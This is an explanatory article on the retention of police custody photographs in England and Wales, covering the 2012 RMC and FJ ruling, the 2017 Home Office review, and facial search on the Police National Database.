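# Police custody images in England and Wales: the 2012 ruling on unlawful retention, facial search and the Biometrics Commissioners' criticism

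## The 2012 High Court ruling on custody photographs

A custody image, or custody photograph, shows the face of a person detained at a police station after arrest. Police forces in England and Wales hold millions of them on their own systems and upload copies to a national database that officers can search by face. Many show people who were neither convicted nor cautioned for the offence in question. How long the police may keep those images has been in dispute since 22 June 2012, when two High Court judges declared the retention policy of the Metropolitan Police (the Met, London's main force) unlawful in *R (RMC and FJ) v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2012). Parliament still has not set a time limit. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the government said it intends to legislate on police use of facial recognition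 and other biometrics, which are physical characteristics that can identify a person.

### The rules on keeping photographs

The power to take and keep custody images comes from section 64A of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (PACE). Parliament added that section through the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, and it took effect that December. Police may photograph anyone detained at a police station, with or without consent, and may remove a head covering or face paint if the person refuses. They may use the picture for any purpose related to preventing or detecting crime, investigating an offence, conducting a prosecution or enforcing a sentence. After that it "may be retained" for the same purposes. The section sets no time limit on retention and has no rule for cases that end without a conviction.

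The working rules came from a statutory Code of Practice on the Management of Police Information (MoPI), which the Home Secretary issued in July 2005, and from the guidance that accompanied it. According to the Association of Chief Police Officers' *Guidance on the Management of Police Information* (2010), the code was a direct result of the Bichard inquiry, which followed Ian Huntley's murder of Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman in 2002. Chief officers had to have regard to the code, and the guidance set out the details. Every record that was accurate and still necessary for policing was kept for at least six years. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Police photo retention policy is unlawful, High Court rules*, quoted the guidance as setting a "presumption in favour of retention". After six years, whether police kept a record depended on the kind of offence. The guidance had four groups, three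 of which matter here.

| Group | Offences | Rule in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Murder, the serious offences specified in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, and some other public protection matters | Keep until the person reaches 100, with a review every ten years to check that the record is adequate and up to date |
| 2 | Other sexual, violent or serious offences | Review after every ten-year clear period, then keep or dispose of the record according to risk |
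| 3 | All other offences | Keep for six years, then either delete automatically or review every five years |

A clear period is the time since the person last came to police attention as an offender or suspect. Scheduled reviews are checks at fixed intervals. The guidance grouped people by the offence police had suspected, whatever came of the suspicion, so each group included people who were "convicted, acquitted, charged, arrested, questioned or implicated". Even in extreme cases, such as a murder arrest over a death that turned out to have natural causes, the remedy was to keep an accurate record and take care in disclosing it. These periods no longer apply, since the College of Policing's *Code of Practice on police information and records management* (2023) replaced the 2005 code.

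Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life. A court applying it first asks whether the state has interfered with private life. If so, the state must show that the interference was "in accordance with the law" and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.

The European Court of Human Rights had applied that test to police records in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008). Police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of one person who had been acquitted and another whose case prosecutors had dropped before trial, and the court found a breach. In May 2011 the UK Supreme Court followed that judgment in *R (GC) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* and declared the national police guidelines on DNA and fingerprints unlawful. The case also raised the issue of photographs, but the justices declined to give a view because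 they had too little evidence on them (Purchase, 2011, *Case Comment*).

Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 (PoFA), which received Royal Assent seven weeks before the RMC and FJ judgment and was not yet in force. It set deletion rules for DNA profiles and fingerprints. If police arrest someone for a "qualifying offence", one on a statutory list of more serious crimes, and no conviction follows, the Act sets a three-year retention period, which a court can extend. It sets no retention period for photographs taken after the same arrest.

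PoFA also created the Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official who oversees how police keep and use biometric material and is now also the Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The statutory remit covers DNA samples, DNA profiles and fingerprints, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Personal information charter*, so it excludes photographs.

### The two claimants

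A police community support officer, a uniformed civilian with limited powers, stopped RMC, a middle-aged woman of good character, for cycling on the footway. Each then accused the other of assault. RMC went to a police station voluntarily on 20 April 2007, and officers arrested her on suspicion of assault occasioning actual bodily harm. A fellow support officer and a man who worked in RMC's block backed opposing accounts. On 2 May, the Crown Prosecution Service decided not to prosecute.

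FJ was 12. He too attended voluntarily, on 3 April 2009, and officers arrested him on suspicion of raping his second cousin. There was no forensic evidence, and the alleged victim's account contained inconsistencies. In June the authorities cancelled his bail and took no further action. Police had photographed both claimants, taken their fingerprints and DNA, and refused requests to destroy the material.

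Both applied to the High Court for judicial review, the procedure for testing whether a public body has acted lawfully. The court refused permission to argue about DNA and fingerprints because *R (GC)* had already dealt with both. That left the photographs and FJ's separate complaint about his entry on the Police National Computer (PNC), the national record of arrests and case outcomes.

Under the MoPI guidance, RMC fell into Group 2, so the six-year minimum applied and the first scheduled review would come after ten years, in 2017 at the earliest. FJ fell into Group 1, so police would keep his photograph until he was 100, in the late 2090s.

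The Met's handling of the requests was muddled. RMC's solicitors wrote in September 2009, but through an oversight nobody put the request to Commander Allan Gibson, the officer responsible, until March 2012, a fortnight before the hearing. He decided it under the Exceptional Case Procedure, guidelines the Supreme Court had declared unlawful the year before. In FJ's case he had not considered the photograph, though he told the court that he would have kept it. He gave reasons for both decisions in his statement but did not mention MoPI, even though the Met argued that MoPI was its policy.

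Lord Justice Richards, who gave the judgment, called this a surprising omission. He nonetheless accepted that MoPI was the policy and could not see how consulting it would have changed either decision; the problem was the terms of the guidance itself.

### Whether keeping a photograph interferes with private life

The Met's barrister, Jeremy Johnson QC, first argued that Article 8 did not apply. Some old Strasbourg decisions supported him. In cases from 1973 to 1996, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases before they reached the court, had found no interference when police kept photographs taken on arrest.

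Richards thought *S and Marper* had overtaken those decisions. The Strasbourg judges in that case had to decide whether fingerprints engaged Article 8. They reasoned that fingerprints contain "external identification features", much as photographs and voice samples do, so the approach to photographs and voices should also apply to fingerprints. Richards applied the comparison in reverse, finding it difficult to see why keeping photographs would not interfere with Article 8 rights if keeping fingerprints did.

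Johnson argued that the fingerprints in *S and Marper* had mattered because they were on a nationwide database and the police meant to keep them permanently and process them regularly by automated means, whereas the Met was defending only a minimum of six years' retention. The High Court rejected the distinction because the Strasbourg court had treated those features as an additional factor, and its reasoning did not depend on them. This part of the ruling applies beyond the facts of the case, because if storage is itself the interference, a claimant does not need to prove that anyone ever searched the picture.

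An English case, *Wood* (2009), also counted against the claimants. It concerned police photographing a man in the street, and Lord Justice Laws had remarked that courts would not ordinarily find a prima facie breach of Article 8 where police act as the public would expect. He had photographs taken on arrest in mind. Richards answered that the remark was not part of the decision, that it rested on the older Strasbourg cases, and that a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy" is only one of several tests. Even on that test he leaned towards the claimants, especially FJ. He drew on *JR 27*, a 2010 Northern Irish case about a 14-year-old boy arrested for burglary but never prosecuted. The judges in that case had pointed out that a custody image records both a person's face and the fact that they were once in custody.

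### Why "in accordance with the law" did not decide the case

The claimants next argued that the rules were too vague and too hard to find. Article 8 requires the law to be easy enough to find and clear enough to show how officials will use their discretion.

Richards was inclined to think section 64A too broad and imprecise on its own, but read with the MoPI guidance, it gave a clear and detailed framework. The Met did worse on accessibility because, although the code and guidance were on the internet, it had not told the public in any of its published documents that it applied these rules to custody images.

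He accepted that this "might well be a sufficient basis" for finding against the Met. But the Met could cure the defect by publishing its policy, and the claimants wanted their photographs deleted, so he put the argument to one side in order to rule on whether the policy itself was proportionate. *Police retention of photographs unlawful, High Court rules* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) goes too far in reporting that he dismissed the argument.

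### Why the policy was disproportionate

In *S and Marper* the Strasbourg court had condemned a "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep fingerprints and DNA. Johnson's main submission was that MoPI was different because it sorted offences into groups, required an assessment of whether each record was necessary, and did not stop the police from deleting a record early in an exceptional case. Johnson also argued that fixed periods were legitimate, since Scotland had a three-year rule for DNA, which Strasbourg had viewed with apparent approval, and PoFA also used fixed periods.

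He also argued that keeping a photograph is a very slight interference but has great value to the police. Commander Gibson's evidence was that officers use custody images, for example, to confirm who they are dealing with, brief patrols about active suspects, help witnesses identify people, and show a detainee's condition if there is later an allegation of assault in custody. Johnson also cited a Court of Appeal judgment in which Lord Justice Waller had said that if police rationally and reasonably see value in keeping old convictions, that should in effect end the matter. That case was about records of convictions, and neither claimant in the 2012 case was challenging such a record.

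The High Court accepted a fair amount of this:

- MoPI was a much more structured system than the one in *S and Marper*.
- It did distinguish between categories of offence, although the categories were very broad. Richards gave RMC's place in Group 2 as the illustration.
- Fixed periods are permissible in principle, and can make decisions more consistent and predictable.

He did not accept that photographs deserved less protection than fingerprints and DNA. The policy had deficiencies "of much the same kind" as those in *S and Marper*, and he thought them just as significant for photographs. He gave three reasons.

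The policy did not adequately distinguish between convicted people and those who had not been charged or had been acquitted. The European Court of Human Rights had been concerned about the stigma of treating people entitled to the presumption of innocence like offenders. Gibson added to this concern by justifying the retention of the photographs partly on the ground that the allegations were still recorded as substantive crimes, with the claimants as the only suspects.

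The length of retention was also an issue. The police would keep the photographs for at least six years, probably much longer given the review dates for RMC and FJ, and potentially indefinitely.

The last reason was FJ's age. He was 12 when police took his picture, and *S and Marper* had warned that keeping the data of unconvicted children may be especially harmful. Under the guidance, his age made no difference to how long police should keep the picture.

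Richards's list does not include two of the claimants' other complaints, that the person in the photograph had no say in the decision and that nobody independent reviewed it. He introduced his reasons with the words "in particular", so he did not reject these complaints, but he did not base his conclusion on them either. He also did not address an argument from the campaign group Liberty, which had intervened in the case, that the court had no evidence that people arrested but not convicted were more likely to be involved in future crime than people never arrested. If Liberty was right, this weakens the main reason for keeping photographs of people who were not convicted for years.

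Lawyers welcomed the ruling. In *Battling the surveillance state*, Mazzola and Rasul called the Met's policy "disproportionate, blanket and indiscriminate", which is harsher than anything Richards said about it. The UK Human Rights Blog, run by a barristers' chambers, supported the result but conceded that there are good liberal reasons for letting police keep such material, such as protecting people vulnerable to crime. It argued for a strict test because contact with the police is very uneven across sex, race and class, and so the burden of retention is too.

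### The remedy

After finding a breach of Article 8 in both cases, the court had to choose a remedy. The claimants wanted it to quash the decision to keep their photographs. The Met asked it to follow *R (GC)*, where the Supreme Court had declared the guidelines unlawful and ordered nothing more.

In *R (GC)*, the justices had not ordered the destruction of DNA and fingerprint data because a bill before Parliament might allow police to keep it. Richards thought this reasoning did not apply to photographs. The bill had since passed as PoFA, it did not cover photographs, and the Met could rewrite its policy on them at any time. He was still inclined to give the force time to reassess the two photographs under a lawful policy before either was destroyed.

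The High Court therefore declared unlawful the Met's "existing policy concerning the retention of custody photographs", which it defined as applying the MoPI code and guidance, but did not order the photographs to be destroyed. It gave the Met a reasonable further period to revise the policy, "measured in months, not years", without fixing a date. In *R (GC)*, Lord Dyson had said that if nothing changed within a reasonable time, the claimants could bring fresh proceedings and would probably win. Richards quoted that passage, and a fresh claim was the obvious recourse here too.

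Later summaries tend to describe the ruling more broadly than the court's formal decision, which covered only one force's policy and two people's photographs. In 2018, the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee described the ruling as a decision that police cannot lawfully hold custody images without distinguishing the convicted from the unconvicted. This was the first of Richards's reasons. The policy consisted of national rules that every chief officer had to take into account, so the same objections would apply to any other force that followed them.

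### What the court did not decide

Liberty had asked the judges to hold that taking a custody photograph, as well as keeping it, engages Article 8. The claimants had not argued this, and Richards declined to rule on it.

The case was not about facial search, in which software compares a picture of an unknown person with stored custody images. Gibson mentioned a Facial Recognition System in evidence as one of the Met's identification tools, and the judge listed it with the others without discussing it further. The judgment does not mention the Police National Database, although Computer Weekly has reported that the court found the retention of custody images in it unlawful.

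FJ lost his challenge to his PNC record, which listed the rape allegation as one of four "non-convictions", next to a drugs matter and two robberies. He wanted that entry removed but had not challenged the Met's local files, which held more detail about the same allegation. Richards found this odd. He said the record would be incomplete and potentially misleading without the entry, and that it would be "profoundly unsatisfactory" if police had to consider a similar allegation in future without knowing about the first. He held that any interference with FJ's private life was small and plainly proportionate. The High Court therefore allowed the police to keep a record of the arrest, although the same judgment found their policy on keeping custody photographs unlawful.

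Richards did not say how long police could lawfully keep an unconvicted person's image. He did not require them to delete it on the day a case collapsed, or automatically at any later point. He left those choices to the Met, which had told him it would revise its policy in the light of PoFA. The Home Office published its own review of image retention in February 2017, four years and eight months after the judgment.

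## The 2017 Home Office review and deletion on request

The High Court's 2012 ruling gave the Met months to write a lawful policy, but the national response, the Home Office's *Review of the Use and Retention of Custody Images*, did not appear until 24 February 2017. Ministers had asked officials in March 2015 for a report that spring.

Researchers studied eight forces: the Met, Essex, North Wales, Thames Valley, Leicestershire, City of London, Merseyside and Durham. Their collections ranged from 26,816 images to 7.8 million. Some forces sent written answers, researchers followed up by telephone, and practitioners checked the results at a workshop. Officials also read the research on how well people recognise faces, and asked the police criminal records office how other countries treat arrest photographs. They searched online for public comments about custody images but did not consult the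 public.

### Who can ask for deletion

The Home Office chose deletion on application rather than the automatic deletion that PoFA requires for DNA profiles and fingerprints. An unconvicted person writes to the chief officer of the force holding the image, who should delete it unless the police need it for their work and have an exceptional reason to keep it. If nobody applies, the force keeps the image until its first scheduled review, which comes after six clear years for the less serious offences in Group 3 and ten for Groups 1 and 2.

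| Person photographed | When they may apply | Presumption, on application or at review | Test for keeping the image | First scheduled review if nobody applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, not convicted | Once the case ends | Deletion | Policing need and an exceptional reason | Six or ten clear years after the case ends |
| Under 18, not convicted | Once the case ends | Deletion (strong) | Policing need and a highly exceptional reason | Six or ten clear years after the case ends |
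| Adult convicted of a recordable offence | Six or ten years after conviction or release | None | Policing need, in proportion to the risk | Six or ten clear years after conviction or release |
| Under 18, convicted of a recordable offence | Six or ten years after conviction or release | Deletion | Policing need and an exceptional reason | Six or ten clear years after conviction or release |

Recordable offences are those police may enter on national records, mostly because they can carry a prison sentence. People convicted of a non-recordable offence must wait six years before applying for deletion. There is then a presumption in favour of deletion, and a strong presumption if they were under 18.

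The Home Office gave five examples of an exceptional reason for keeping an unconvicted person's image, and said that there could be others:

- a risk assessment suggests that the person may do substantial harm;
- intelligence or evidence suggests that they are dangerous;
- they are a suspect in another active investigation;
- they have known links to organised crime or terrorism;
- police need the image to enforce a civil order, such as one against antisocial behaviour.

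For an unconvicted person photographed as a child, the risk of harm must be "very substantial", but the other four examples are the same. A force that refuses must give its reasons, unless it has compelling grounds for withholding them. An unconvicted applicant can apply again after 12 months or after the next scheduled review, whichever comes first. A convicted applicant must wait another five years, or ten for an offence in Group 1 or 2.

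The rules cover photographs that police already held in 2017 as well as new ones. They treat a caution as a conviction. Someone acquitted of one charge but convicted of another counts as convicted if police took the photograph in connection with both.

### RMC and FJ under the new rules

RMC, the cyclist prosecutors decided not to charge, could have applied as soon as the regime began, with a presumption of deletion in her favour. Nothing in the High Court's account of her case matches any of the Home Office's five exceptional reasons. Commander Gibson justified keeping her picture on the grounds that the alleged assault was still recorded as a crime and she was the only suspect. Those grounds are not on the Home Office's list either, although the list is open-ended.

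If she did not apply, her first review would fall in May 2017, ten clear years after the decision of 2 May 2007 not to prosecute. It would have fallen at roughly the same time under the policy the court declared unlawful, but the new rules changed its likely outcome.

FJ gained more from the 2017 regime. Under the old guidance, police would have kept his photograph until he was 100. Under the new regime he could apply for deletion at once, with a strong presumption in his favour. If he did not apply, police would first review the photograph when he was about 22, ten clear years after they dropped the rape case on 23 June 2009.

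That date assumes no further contact with the police as a suspect. Any such contact restarts the clear period, even if it also ends without a conviction. FJ's PNC record also listed a drugs matter and two robberies. The judgment does not give their dates, but if any of them came after June 2009, his first review would be later. His right to apply for deletion would not change, because clear periods govern only scheduled reviews.

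### How far the regime cures the defects

The court's first objection was that the Met's policy did not adequately distinguish between convicted and unconvicted people. The new regime does distinguish between them when they apply for deletion. An unconvicted adult can apply immediately and expect deletion, while an adult convicted of a recordable offence has to wait for years and has no presumption of deletion. The improvement is much smaller for people who never apply, because police keep photographs of both groups for the same six or ten clear years and the presumption only matters after that. The risk of stigma therefore remains for anyone who does not know they can apply.

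The length of retention has the same weakness. A successful application can reduce it to weeks, but without one the six-year and ten-year periods that Lord Justice Richards counted against the Met still apply. A force can also still keep an image indefinitely, because it may find an exceptional reason to do so at every review, and each new suspicion postpones the next review.

The Home Office partly addressed the court's concerns about age. Children have a stronger presumption of deletion than adults, and the reviewers accepted that a child's photograph goes out of date quickly. But a 12-year-old's photograph is first reviewed no sooner than an adult's.

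The claimants had also complained that nobody independent reviewed the decision, and that did not change. The chief officer decides, and the Home Office's remedy for people who were refused was to apply again to the same force. By contrast, police must persuade a court if they want to keep an unconvicted person's DNA profile beyond PoFA's three years. The Home Office said only that it was considering whether to extend the Biometrics Commissioner's remit to custody images. Richards had not based his ruling on this complaint, so the lack of independent review does not by itself put the regime in conflict with the judgment.

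### The case against copying the DNA rules

The Home Office gave five reasons for rejecting a regime like PoFA's. One was that forces would have to weed out old images by hand, at great expense. The other four concerned how photographs differ from DNA and fingerprints, and they are weaker than they look.

The review began by noting, correctly, that PACE has detailed retention rules for DNA and fingerprints but none for photographs. But this was the gap the review was meant to address, and ministers had asked for options that included changing legislation.

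The review also argued that photographs are less intrusive than DNA and fingerprints, because most people show their faces in public all the time and many post them on Facebook. But the High Court had already quoted a Strasbourg case in which the court said that, although anyone can see a person walking down the street, private life may be at stake once a "systematic or permanent record" exists. Unlike a custody image, a Facebook picture also does not show that its subject was once arrested. The terms of reference had required officials to assess the opposite claim, that searchable databases of faces threaten privacy more than databases of DNA and fingerprints. An annex quotes Alastair MacGregor, then Biometrics Commissioner, making that argument in 2014, but the chapter that rejects a PoFA-style regime contains no response to it.

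The third difference was in how police use the material. Officers show custody images to patrols and witnesses, which they cannot do with a DNA profile. This makes photographs useful, but it does not justify keeping an unconvicted person's image for longer than their DNA. Richards was given a similar list of uses and still found the policy disproportionate.

One of the Home Office's eight case studies also makes it harder to argue that photographs and fingerprints need different rules. Police arrested a man for immigration offences, did not charge him, and destroyed his fingerprints and DNA, as the law required. When they later arrested him for cannabis farming, he gave a false name, and his biometrics matched nothing. A facial search found his old custody image, and he went to prison for six months. This case is the review's best evidence for keeping unconvicted people's photographs, and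 the only one of the eight that clearly involves an image of someone police had not charged.

The last of the four was that a photograph loses value as the face changes, whereas DNA and fingerprints keep theirs. If so, police should keep photographs for less time than DNA. Yet under PoFA they can keep an unconvicted person's DNA for three years, or five with an extension, while the photograph from the same arrest can stay for ten. Old images can still be useful, though. In another case study, police reopened an 18-year-old rape case, and a witness picked out the suspect from a photograph taken around the time of the offence, over an unrelated vehicle crime. He received an 18-year sentence. The picture presumably helped because it showed him as he looked then. Such cases support keeping some images for a long time, but the review did not estimate how often they happen, or how often the person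 pictured had no conviction.

Other countries used both models. In Belgium, the Netherlands and several other EU states, people could ask for deletion as soon as a case ended without conviction. The Home Office cited Belgium and the Netherlands as precedents. Scotland deleted images from its criminal history system and from the PND within six months of an investigation that ended without a conviction. The Home Office attributed the difference between Scotland's practice and that of England and Wales to Scotland's technology.

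### The ethics group and the Science and Technology Committee

The Home Office then sent the finished review to its own advisers, the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group. That August, the group's chair, Chris Hughes, replied in *Ethical advice on the Home Office Review of the Use and Retention* (2017) that too little evidence had been published to call facial images less intrusive than DNA. Some people might well find a picture of their face more personal than the string of numbers in a DNA profile. The group was also disappointed that nobody had consulted the public.

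The group's most serious criticism was that the scheme could not work at scale. The Home Office had not publicised the right to apply, so few of those entitled to deletion were likely to know about it. If the Home Office did publicise it and everyone entitled applied, the work would overwhelm the police. In these respects the group considered the regime "not fit for purpose". It added that having to write to a chief officer might put off people who avoid dealing with the justice system, or whose first language is not English. It recommended holding a public consultation before the next review and designing future computer systems to delete custody images automatically.

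Alex MacDonald (2017), who ran the Home Office's identity policy unit, answered in December. He agreed that consulting people was an important part of making policy but could not promise a consultation, because ministers would have to decide. He said his unit was assessing the practical implications of automatic deletion while the Home Office replaced the facial matching part of the PND. He did not respond to the criticism that the scheme depended on people not knowing about it.

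Early figures suggest that very few people knew they could request deletion. The Home Office had no national figures of its own, but a May 2018 report by the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee cited a Press Association survey of 37 forces. Those forces had received 67 requests by October 2017, and had decided 48 and refused 14 of those. A refusal rate of 29% seems high for a system with a presumption of deletion, but the published figures do not include how many applicants were unconvicted.

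The committee called the government's approach "unacceptable" because unconvicted people might not know they could apply for deletion, and because their photographs should not have less protection than their DNA or fingerprints. It wanted the next generation of police computers to delete unconvicted people's images automatically, and a comprehensive manual deletion exercise if those computers were late. It also asked the government to explain why it thought deletion on application was a lawful response to the 2012 ruling, and to set out the legal advice behind that view.

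Before the committee reported, Baroness Williams, the Home Office minister, told it that unconvicted people already had a right to apply for deletion and a presumption in their favour. She said manual weeding would have "significant costs", which forces would have to meet by cutting something else. The department expected a new national platform to allow much more flexible automatic deletion. In effect, she argued that the better system was unaffordable for now. The committee largely accepted that old technology explained the policy, but not that it justified leaving people without protection in the meantime.

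### Gaughran and the UK Supreme Court

The Home Office had also relied on a 2015 UK Supreme Court judgment about Fergus Gaughran, who pleaded guilty to drink-driving after police in Northern Ireland stopped him in 2008. He was fined £50 and banned from driving for 12 months. The police kept his photograph, fingerprints and DNA profile and intended to keep them indefinitely, which the court held by a majority was proportionate. The review quoted Lord Clarke as saying that the rights and expectations of convicted people "differ significantly" from those of unconvicted people, but the words came from the High Court in Northern Ireland, whose analysis he had adopted.

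Gaughran took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found a breach of Article 8 in February 2020 (*Gaughran v. the United Kingdom*). The police had kept his data without regard to the seriousness of the offence or the need to hold it indefinitely, and he had no real possibility of a review. Of the 31 states the court surveyed, only Ireland and North Macedonia generally kept such photographs without limit.

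The judgment removed the authority of the Supreme Court's conclusion, but police may still treat convicted and unconvicted people differently, which is the point for which the Home Office had cited the case. It raised the minimum protection for people with a minor conviction, and this makes long retention of an innocent person's picture harder to defend. The Supreme Court had also noted that Gaughran's photograph was on a standalone database with no facial matching. By July 2016, the PND held over 16 million images that police could search by face, so even the original ruling was a poor guide to the position in England and Wales.

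Michael Zander argued in *Overstepping the mark on indefinite retention* (2020) that the Gaughran decision would require changes to the retention rules throughout the UK. The need is less obvious for custody images than for DNA and fingerprints. The 2017 regime already gave convicted people a right to apply for deletion and required periodic reviews, neither of which Gaughran had, whereas PoFA allows police to keep most convicted adults' DNA profiles and fingerprints indefinitely.

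### The second review and the current guidance

The Home Office had recommended another review for 2020 and began one in 2019, but that review has not replaced the 2017 rules. The College of Policing's *Review, retention and disposal* (2013), the national guidance for forces, still cited the 2017 review as its basis in July 2026 and did not mention a later one. The College last updated the guidance in August 2023, after the new code of practice replaced MoPI, but kept the three offence groups and very similar review periods.

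The presumptions are also almost unchanged. The guidance adds that applicants must send photographic identification and proof of address, and apply separately for each arrest. Forces should explain the process on their websites and, when they delete an image, look for copies on local and national systems. Someone who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, a form of outside scrutiny that the 2017 review did not mention.

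Other parts of the guidance favour retention. An officer considering an application answers a list of risk questions about the person's substance misuse, mental state and capacity for serious harm. A "yes" does not decide the application, because the officer must weigh the risk against the person's rights. The clear period restarts after an arrest, an intelligence report naming someone as a person of interest, or the refusal of a firearms application.

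Forces may delete Group 3 records without manual review after six clear years, if their data is good enough. This is the closest the guidance comes to automatic deletion, but it is optional and applies whether or not the person was convicted. It does not cover Groups 1 and 2, so it would not have helped RMC or FJ. The old instruction was that forces "must" keep Group 1 information until the person is 100. The College now says they "may" do so, with a review every ten years to check that retention is still justified. A force that deletes a photograph at one of these reviews does not have to tell the person in it.

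## Facial search on the Police National Database and the obstacles to automatic deletion

The Police National Database (PND) did not exist when police photographed RMC in 2007. Officers have been able to search its custody images by face since 28 March 2014, according to the Home Office's 2017 review, but the department's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software gives the year as 2013. A photograph kept after any arrest can now come up as a possible match in an investigation by a force that has never dealt with the person in it.

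### The path of one image

An officer photographs the detainee in the custody suite. Of the eight forces the Home Office studied, three used a camera or webcam and three used a photo booth. Most kept a single front-facing picture for each arrest. The force stores the picture on its own computer system, usually Niche, Athena or NSPIS, as part of the detention record.

Officers should first check that the picture would be useful, since the force may already have a recent one of the same person. The local system then sends a copy to the PND. By the time of the 2017 review, all but nine forces were uploading images. The Met was the largest force not doing so.

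Software adds the copy to a searchable gallery by extracting facial features that it can compare with those of other faces. Some images are too poor in quality for this. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reported that Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate had warned that a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 was unusable for facial recognition.

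A search begins with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The officer should already have tried to identify the person through the PNC and other systems. The software scores how similar the probe is to the faces in the gallery and returns from zero to 50 possible matches, closest first. The PND does not keep the probe, but it logs who ran the search.

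A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who should look for other evidence before acting on it. Police treat the match as intelligence, not as evidence of identity. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes an inspection published in November 2026. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know the results were only intelligence, and that some made too few other enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on a match had led to inappropriate action. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted.

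A national search is valuable because suspects travel. In one Home Office case study, CCTV showed a man leaning over the counter of a Durham bookmaker's and taking money from the till. A PND search found a picture that Police Scotland had uploaded the year before. He admitted the theft and went to prison for six weeks.

### Images, people and searches

In July 2016 the PND held over 19 million custody images, of which over 16 million were in the searchable gallery. In December 2025 the Home Office said users could search about 19 million. In 2026 POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, gave a lower figure of over 16.5 million facial records. The Home Office and POST may have counted differently.

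These figures are counts of images, not people. Someone arrested three times may have three pictures on the PND, possibly from three different forces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the best available indication of how much duplication there is. Its test used about 180,000 Met custody images of about 116,000 people, or roughly 1.6 images each. At that rate, 19 million images would show about 12 million people. This is only a rough guide, because the sample came from one force and had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups.

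Facial searches have become much more common. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported more than half a million PND facial searches between 2018 and 2024. Police ran more than 250,000 facial searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. By December 2025 the Home Office put PND facial searches at around 25,000 a month. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cited an inspectors' count of 291,341 police searches, close to a year's worth at that rate.

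Use of facial search varies greatly between forces. The Met ran 31,078 PND searches in 2023–24, almost six times as many as Greater Manchester Police, according to Home Office statistics published by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. The inspectorate has encouraged further growth by recommending that police search the PND before closing any investigation in which they have a suspect's image.

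### Why deletion is automatic for DNA but not for photographs

The Home Office's *Custody Images* (2019), a discussion paper that was not official policy, explained the technical difference. The PNC uses one reference number for the arrest and another, a criminal records number, for the person. Together they allow it to follow a case to its outcome and then delete the DNA profile and fingerprints when PoFA requires it.

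Photographs do not have this link. Forces file them by custody event, on local systems that generally have no connection to the courts or the Crown Prosecution Service. These systems therefore usually have no record of whether a case ended in a conviction, and cannot pick out the images of people who were acquitted or never charged.

Each image also exists in more than one copy, with the force holding the master and the PND a replica. Deleting the replica removes the person from national searches, but officers can still use the force's copy in briefings or show it to witnesses. Some forces, including Leicestershire, can also search their own collections by face.

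The 2019 paper suggested that a deletion on the national system could trigger one on the local system, or that the national copy could become the master. Forces could also give up their local collections and use a single national store. For existing images, the paper suggested matching them to case outcomes, either on a planned new police data platform or by hand, or deleting whole collections that could not be shown to comply with the 2012 ruling.

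Officials called automatic deletion "difficult, but achievable" and gave an early estimate that it could be working in a test system in 2022 and in live use from early 2023. They also wrote that the 2012 judgment required, at a minimum, the deletion of images of people found not guilty. This goes further than anything Lord Justice Richards ordered, and makes the delay harder to explain as a disagreement about the law. In October 2023, after the estimated date had passed, the police and the Home Office began a national programme to make the handling of custody images more consistent, according to Computer Weekly. Three years later, inspectors were still finding images that forces should have deleted.

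### The claim that deletion is impractical

The Home Office's 2017 objection to deleting old images by hand has some merit. Local systems cannot identify people who were not convicted, so a force would have to check everyone's images to find the ones to delete. If each check took five minutes, 16 million images would take about 1.3 million hours, or roughly 800 people working for a year. The review gave no estimate of its own, saying only that the exercise would cost "a considerable amount of money".

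The argument is much weaker for new photographs. Forces could record case outcomes alongside them from the start, and the review itself recommended that future systems include court and prosecution data. Each year without such a link adds more images that someone will eventually have to check.

In 2017, seven forces already used Athena, a system that can delete images automatically according to preset criteria, such as how long the force has held them. The force has to turn this function on. The function does not show that police systems could delete only unconvicted people's images, because a time limit applied to every image would also remove those of convicted people. For forces with Athena, the obstacle to automatic deletion was partly a choice to keep convicted people's images for longer.

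Scotland managed custody images on the national database better. According to the 2017 review, Police Scotland added an image to its criminal history system, and through it to the PND, only after charging the person. The criminal history system records case outcomes, so police could remove the image from both databases within six months if there was no conviction.

Scotland had largely stopped unconvicted people from appearing in national facial searches, but Police Scotland still kept local copies of their photographs for six years for common crimes and twelve for serious ones. Both periods are at least as long as the wait for a first scheduled review in England and Wales.

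Police in England and Wales could copy the first step, uploading images only after charge, without waiting for a link to the courts, because they know whom they have charged. This would keep people like RMC and FJ out of the PND, but not people who are charged and later acquitted. Police would also lose some useful matches, such as the one that identified the cannabis farmer who gave a false name, because they had not charged him after his earlier arrest.

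### What retention changes for an unconvicted person

Until police delete a person's photograph from the gallery of searchable images, a facial search can return it as a possible match in an investigation that has nothing to do with that person.

Fraser Sampson, a former Biometrics Commissioner, estimated in February 2023 that the PND held "probably several million" images unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly. If three million images in a gallery of 16 million showed unconvicted people, they would make up about 19% of it. If false matches fell evenly across the gallery, a list of 50 wrong candidates would include about nine of them.

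Three million is an illustrative figure, 16 million was the gallery's size in 2016, and the sum assumes that all three million images are searchable. With 19 million images in the gallery, the share falls to 16%. If there were only 500,000 images of unconvicted people, it would be about 3%. These percentages count images rather than people. They also don't measure wrongful arrests, because officers should reject most false matches. The sum assumes that false matches fall evenly, but official testing has shown that they do not.

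### Tests of the PND algorithm

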